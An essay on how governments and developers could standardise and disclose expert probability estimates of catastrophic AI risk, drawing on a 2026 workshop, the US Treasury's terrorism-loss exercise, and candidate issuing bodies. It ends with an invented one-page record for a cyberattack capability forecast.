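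People can comply even with a disclosure rule without thinking. Staff might learn which phrases satisfy the regulator and copy last year's paragraph on disagreement into this year's record. The organiser might invite ten experts who are unlikely to cause trouble. Nobody's decision changes, but a manager may now trust a colleague's guess they would otherwise have questioned, because it comes with a completed form. Filling in the form also takes time that staff could have spent testing the model, and workshop participants were already concerned that AI evaluation and risk modelling have too few resources.

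A short record and random checks would reduce this problem. Suppose 8 of a developer's 40 records contain reasons that the experts never gave. If the regulator picks five records at random and interviews an expert behind each one, it has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the eight. The developer can't know in advance which five will be picked. But the interviews require staff who understand the subject, and a regulator without such staff would check only whether the records are complete.

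The hardest objection to answer is that developers could capture the drafting process. They employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and they can send more of them to drafting meetings than a university or charity can. They may agree on a standard that they already meet but that is expensive for a smaller competitor. After an accident, a developer could also defend itself by saying it followed the official guidance.

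Developers have even more control when no one else writes any rules, but they could still influence official guidance, and a weak official standard could make it harder to ask for a stronger one later. The standard would do less damage if it stated that a complete record doesn't make an estimate correct or a release acceptable, and if it lapsed after two years unless the issuer renewed it. Even with these protections, the objections are strong reasons against a mandatory protocol today, but much weaker reasons against a one-page disclosure.

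### What the 2026 workshop proposed

The 22 workshop participants discussed institutions as well as methods. They focused on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and on some ways people could lose control of AI.

Some of them argued that developers should have to build at least the basic risk model, which independent evaluators would then check, challenge or extend using their own information. This saves evaluators from starting from nothing, but it also lets the developer choose the starting point, and an evaluator may correct the numbers without noticing that the model omits a route to harm. Asking evaluators to list the main routes before they see the developer's model would help them notice omissions.

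Evaluators can't check a whole risk model against catastrophes that haven't happened, so the participants propose validating its components as a partial solution. If analysts assume that 20% of novices can complete some task with AI, and 5% succeed in a trial, they can correct that step of the model. The trial doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

Participants wanted tiered disclosure, with more detail for trusted bodies than for the public. They suggested that sharing a risk model's structure may often be more useful than sharing its numbers, which can be sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. An outside specialist could spot a missing attack route from a diagram alone. But readers need the experts' individual answers to judge an expert estimate, and a developer could withhold those answers by calling all numbers sensitive. A better rule would be to withhold the details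 of an attack but publish the percentages, unless a percentage itself would help an attacker.

Participants also saw the appeal of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Different groups would build their own AI risk models, and one body would compare them and summarize the results. This would keep the variety that a single official model would remove. Even if the groups disagreed about the yearly damage, they might agree about which safeguard would prevent the most, and a government could act on that agreement.

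The IPCC also has weaknesses. It works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. Developers and governments with a stake in AI could exert the same pressure on a similar body. A smaller expert body would reach conclusions more easily but would find it harder to win trust and get access to confidential information. The IPCC is also slow, with its main assessments published years apart.

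Some governments want an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed an initiative for one by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries. The US government opposes international AI regulation. Without US support, such a body might struggle to get confidential evidence from many of the leading developers.

Workshop participants didn't settle the questions that a binding protocol would have to answer, including which validation standards would be sufficient, how detailed a risk model should be, and whether forecasters or language models can replace specialists. They also didn't agree on how often to update risk models, though most thought a fixed calendar isn't enough. But one of the paper's recommendations, structured disclosure of assumptions and evidence, doesn't depend on these answers.

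### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and asks insurers what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

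In the 2026 terrorism scenario, attackers blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how quickly insurers should assume cloud service returns. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers in this market, and at least 90% respond. A third party collects the answers and sends them to the Treasury in anonymous, combined form. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

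This is an encouraging precedent for a regular, fairly cheap mandatory exercise with a precise question. Each insurer can also look up which buildings and businesses it covers, which no outside expert can do. The Treasury can add up the insurers' answers because they are largely separate parts of a total, whereas ten AI experts estimating the chance of a catastrophe give competing answers to one question.

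That advantage would shrink for AI. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which some insurers exclude AI losses, others cover them explicitly, and others have policies that don't mention AI. If an AI disaster costs $100 billion and policies cover a tenth of it, insurers could correctly report $10 billion in losses, which a careless reader would mistake for the full cost. An AI exercise would therefore have to include questions about uninsured losses, which insurers know less about.

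Insurers may also lack the necessary expertise. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that AI threats are too new and poorly understood for anyone to price. But to set a price, an insurer needs to know how likely a disaster is, while the Treasury's exercise only requires an estimate of the losses if it happens. An insurer can estimate the losses from a week without cloud computing whether terrorists or an AI agent caused the outage.

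The exercise therefore provides an estimate of the damage but not of the probability. Carpenter and his co-authors mention a modelled attack on nuclear plants with losses of over $240 billion. The expected loss is $240 million a year if such an attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, but only $2.4 million a year if it happens once in 100,000 years. A government can't work out which frequency is right from the damage estimate, however accurate that estimate is.

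*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, goes further. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that underwriters then estimate the probability and losses. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each round of scenario writing moves some events out of the last group, so analysts can start to estimate them. The paper also recommends keeping the two teams independent, because writers who knew which scenarios the underwriters considered too unlikely to matter might stop writing them.

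Carpenter (2026) argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears and reveal neglected risks. It could calm fears by showing that a frightening scenario would cause limited damage or would require several unlikely events. But underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to draw on, so they would need to disclose as much about their probabilities as anyone else. Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The government could start with the inexpensive part and ask insurers to estimate only losses, not probabilities.

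Loss estimates can come from interested parties too. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report that puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. An AI insurance start-up published the report, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The figure may be reasonable, but a company that sells AI insurance benefits when customers worry about large losses. A compulsory exercise across hundreds of insurers depends less on any one company's interests.

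### Possible issuers

The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal powers. The Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models and demand information from them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The office can also call on outside scientists. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that an expert group including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio advised the office on its requests to Anthropic and OpenAI.

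The Code doesn't specify how to run an expert panel, but the office could add instructions without new legislation. The European Commission's report on responsibility for risk came out 15 months after the Code. A similar report on estimates of probability and severity could recommend a standard record. The main doubt is capacity, since Uuk reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

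The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a natural choice to write a handbook, but it is in a weak position. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said in the same article that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. If political staff can influence what the center publishes, keeping developers out of the drafting won't make its guidance independent.

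CAISSI still issues advice. On 16 October, it and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should carry out structured risk assessments before training runs and start only when their leaders are satisfied with the results. The practices are voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes, and they cover incidents, not experts' probabilities. But a page on recording expert estimates would fit well into the advice on risk assessments.

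The White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it's therefore unclear which models the framework covers. Outsiders also can't use the framework to compare estimates until it is published.

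US policy may change after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress. California's SB 53 already gives developers a common threshold for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage), and state guidance could start from that.

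The UK AI Security Institute has relevant experience and more money than CAISSI, but it is a research body that can't compel developers to follow its advice. It already has a protocol for capability elicitation. A companion protocol for questioning experts would have to cover different problems, such as conflicts of interest and the wording of probability questions.

The way the AI Security Institute wrote its protocol is still a useful example. It standardised elicitation experiments across its teams over two months, while EPA's white paper took six years. The institute's checklist calls for a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers report both positive and negative results in a consistent format. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, which a working group develops. It could test a record for expert estimates in the same way, starting with its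 own assessments, and publish which parts its staff found useless.

International standards bodies can reach more countries than any single regulator. Their standards are normally voluntary, but laws and contracts can refer to them, and a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. One general standard for risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, already includes the Delphi method, though it wasn't written for frontier AI. However, standards bodies are slow. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the harmonised standards were late. A standards body would be better suited to adopting a record after others have tested it than to writing the first version.

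Developers acting jointly could move fastest. They could agree on question wordings through an industry association or the Code's signatory Taskforce, which has already discussed pooling forecasts. They know which questions come up in release decisions and what evidence exists, so they should help write the questions. Because they also have an interest in lenient rules, a public body should decide what they have to disclose.

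The institutions could divide the work according to their strengths. The UK institute could draft and test a record, the AI Office could request it from developers, and a standards body could adopt it once it has stopped changing much.

### A one-page record

The following record is invented. It concerns a capability forecast, but most of its lines would suit other AI questions too.

| Item | Entry |
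| --- | --- |
| Question | What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, an AI model completes at least 10 of the 20 cyberattack simulations in a named test without human help? |
| Conditions | Any developer's model counts, released or not. Testers may use any tools and spend up to $5,000 per simulation. An independent tester must repeat the result. |
| Decision | When the developer must have its next set of safeguards ready |
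| Organiser | A university team; the developer paid but could not edit the results |
| Experts | 24 invited, 10 took part: six outsiders and four of the developer's employees, three of whom own shares |
| Evidence | File dated 4 January 2027. Only the employees had seen test results for an unreleased model. |
| Procedure | Private estimates, a two-hour discussion, second private estimates |
| First answers | Outsiders: 10%, 25%, 35%, 40%, 55%, 70%. Employees: 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%. |
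| Final answers | Outsiders: 20%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 60%. Employees: 55%, 70%, 75%, 80%. |
| Combined result | Median of 52.5%, using a rule fixed before the first answers |
| Main disagreement | Whether progress on short simulations will carry over to long ones |
| Other elicitations | None on this question in the past year |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or when a model completes seven simulations |
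| Later check | The organiser will publish the outcome and each group's score in January 2028 |

The outsiders' median is 37.5% and the employees' is 72.5%, and only one outsider gave a higher estimate than the lowest employee. Someone who saw only the 52.5% would miss this split and might think the experts considered the outcome about as likely as not. The line on evidence suggests that the groups differ because the outsiders hadn't seen the unreleased model's results. A regulator could test this by showing them the results and asking them to estimate again.

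The experts' first answers are worth reporting briefly because they show how the discussion changed their estimates. The range narrowed from 10–85% to 20–80%, but the overall median didn't move and the gap between the two groups hardly changed. If all ten experts had started far apart and finished at 50%, a reader would want to know why, including whether one confident speaker had persuaded them.

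The number of invitations matters too, because the panel may overstate the probability if most of the 14 people who didn't take part were sceptics. The organiser should keep the experts' names and written reasons on file so that a regulator can check whether the summary of the disagreement is fair.

For a rare catastrophe, the organiser would ask about a defined harm and AI's causal role in it instead of a test score, and would score forecasts of nearer events in place of the later check. Reporting a band may also be more honest than reporting a precise percentage. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when historical data are scarce. A band from 0.1% to 1% is more informative than the word "low" and doesn't suggest that anyone can distinguish 0.4% from 0.5%. But estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall into different bands although they are nearly the same,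 while 1.1% and 9% share one. The record should therefore keep every expert's own answer next to the band.
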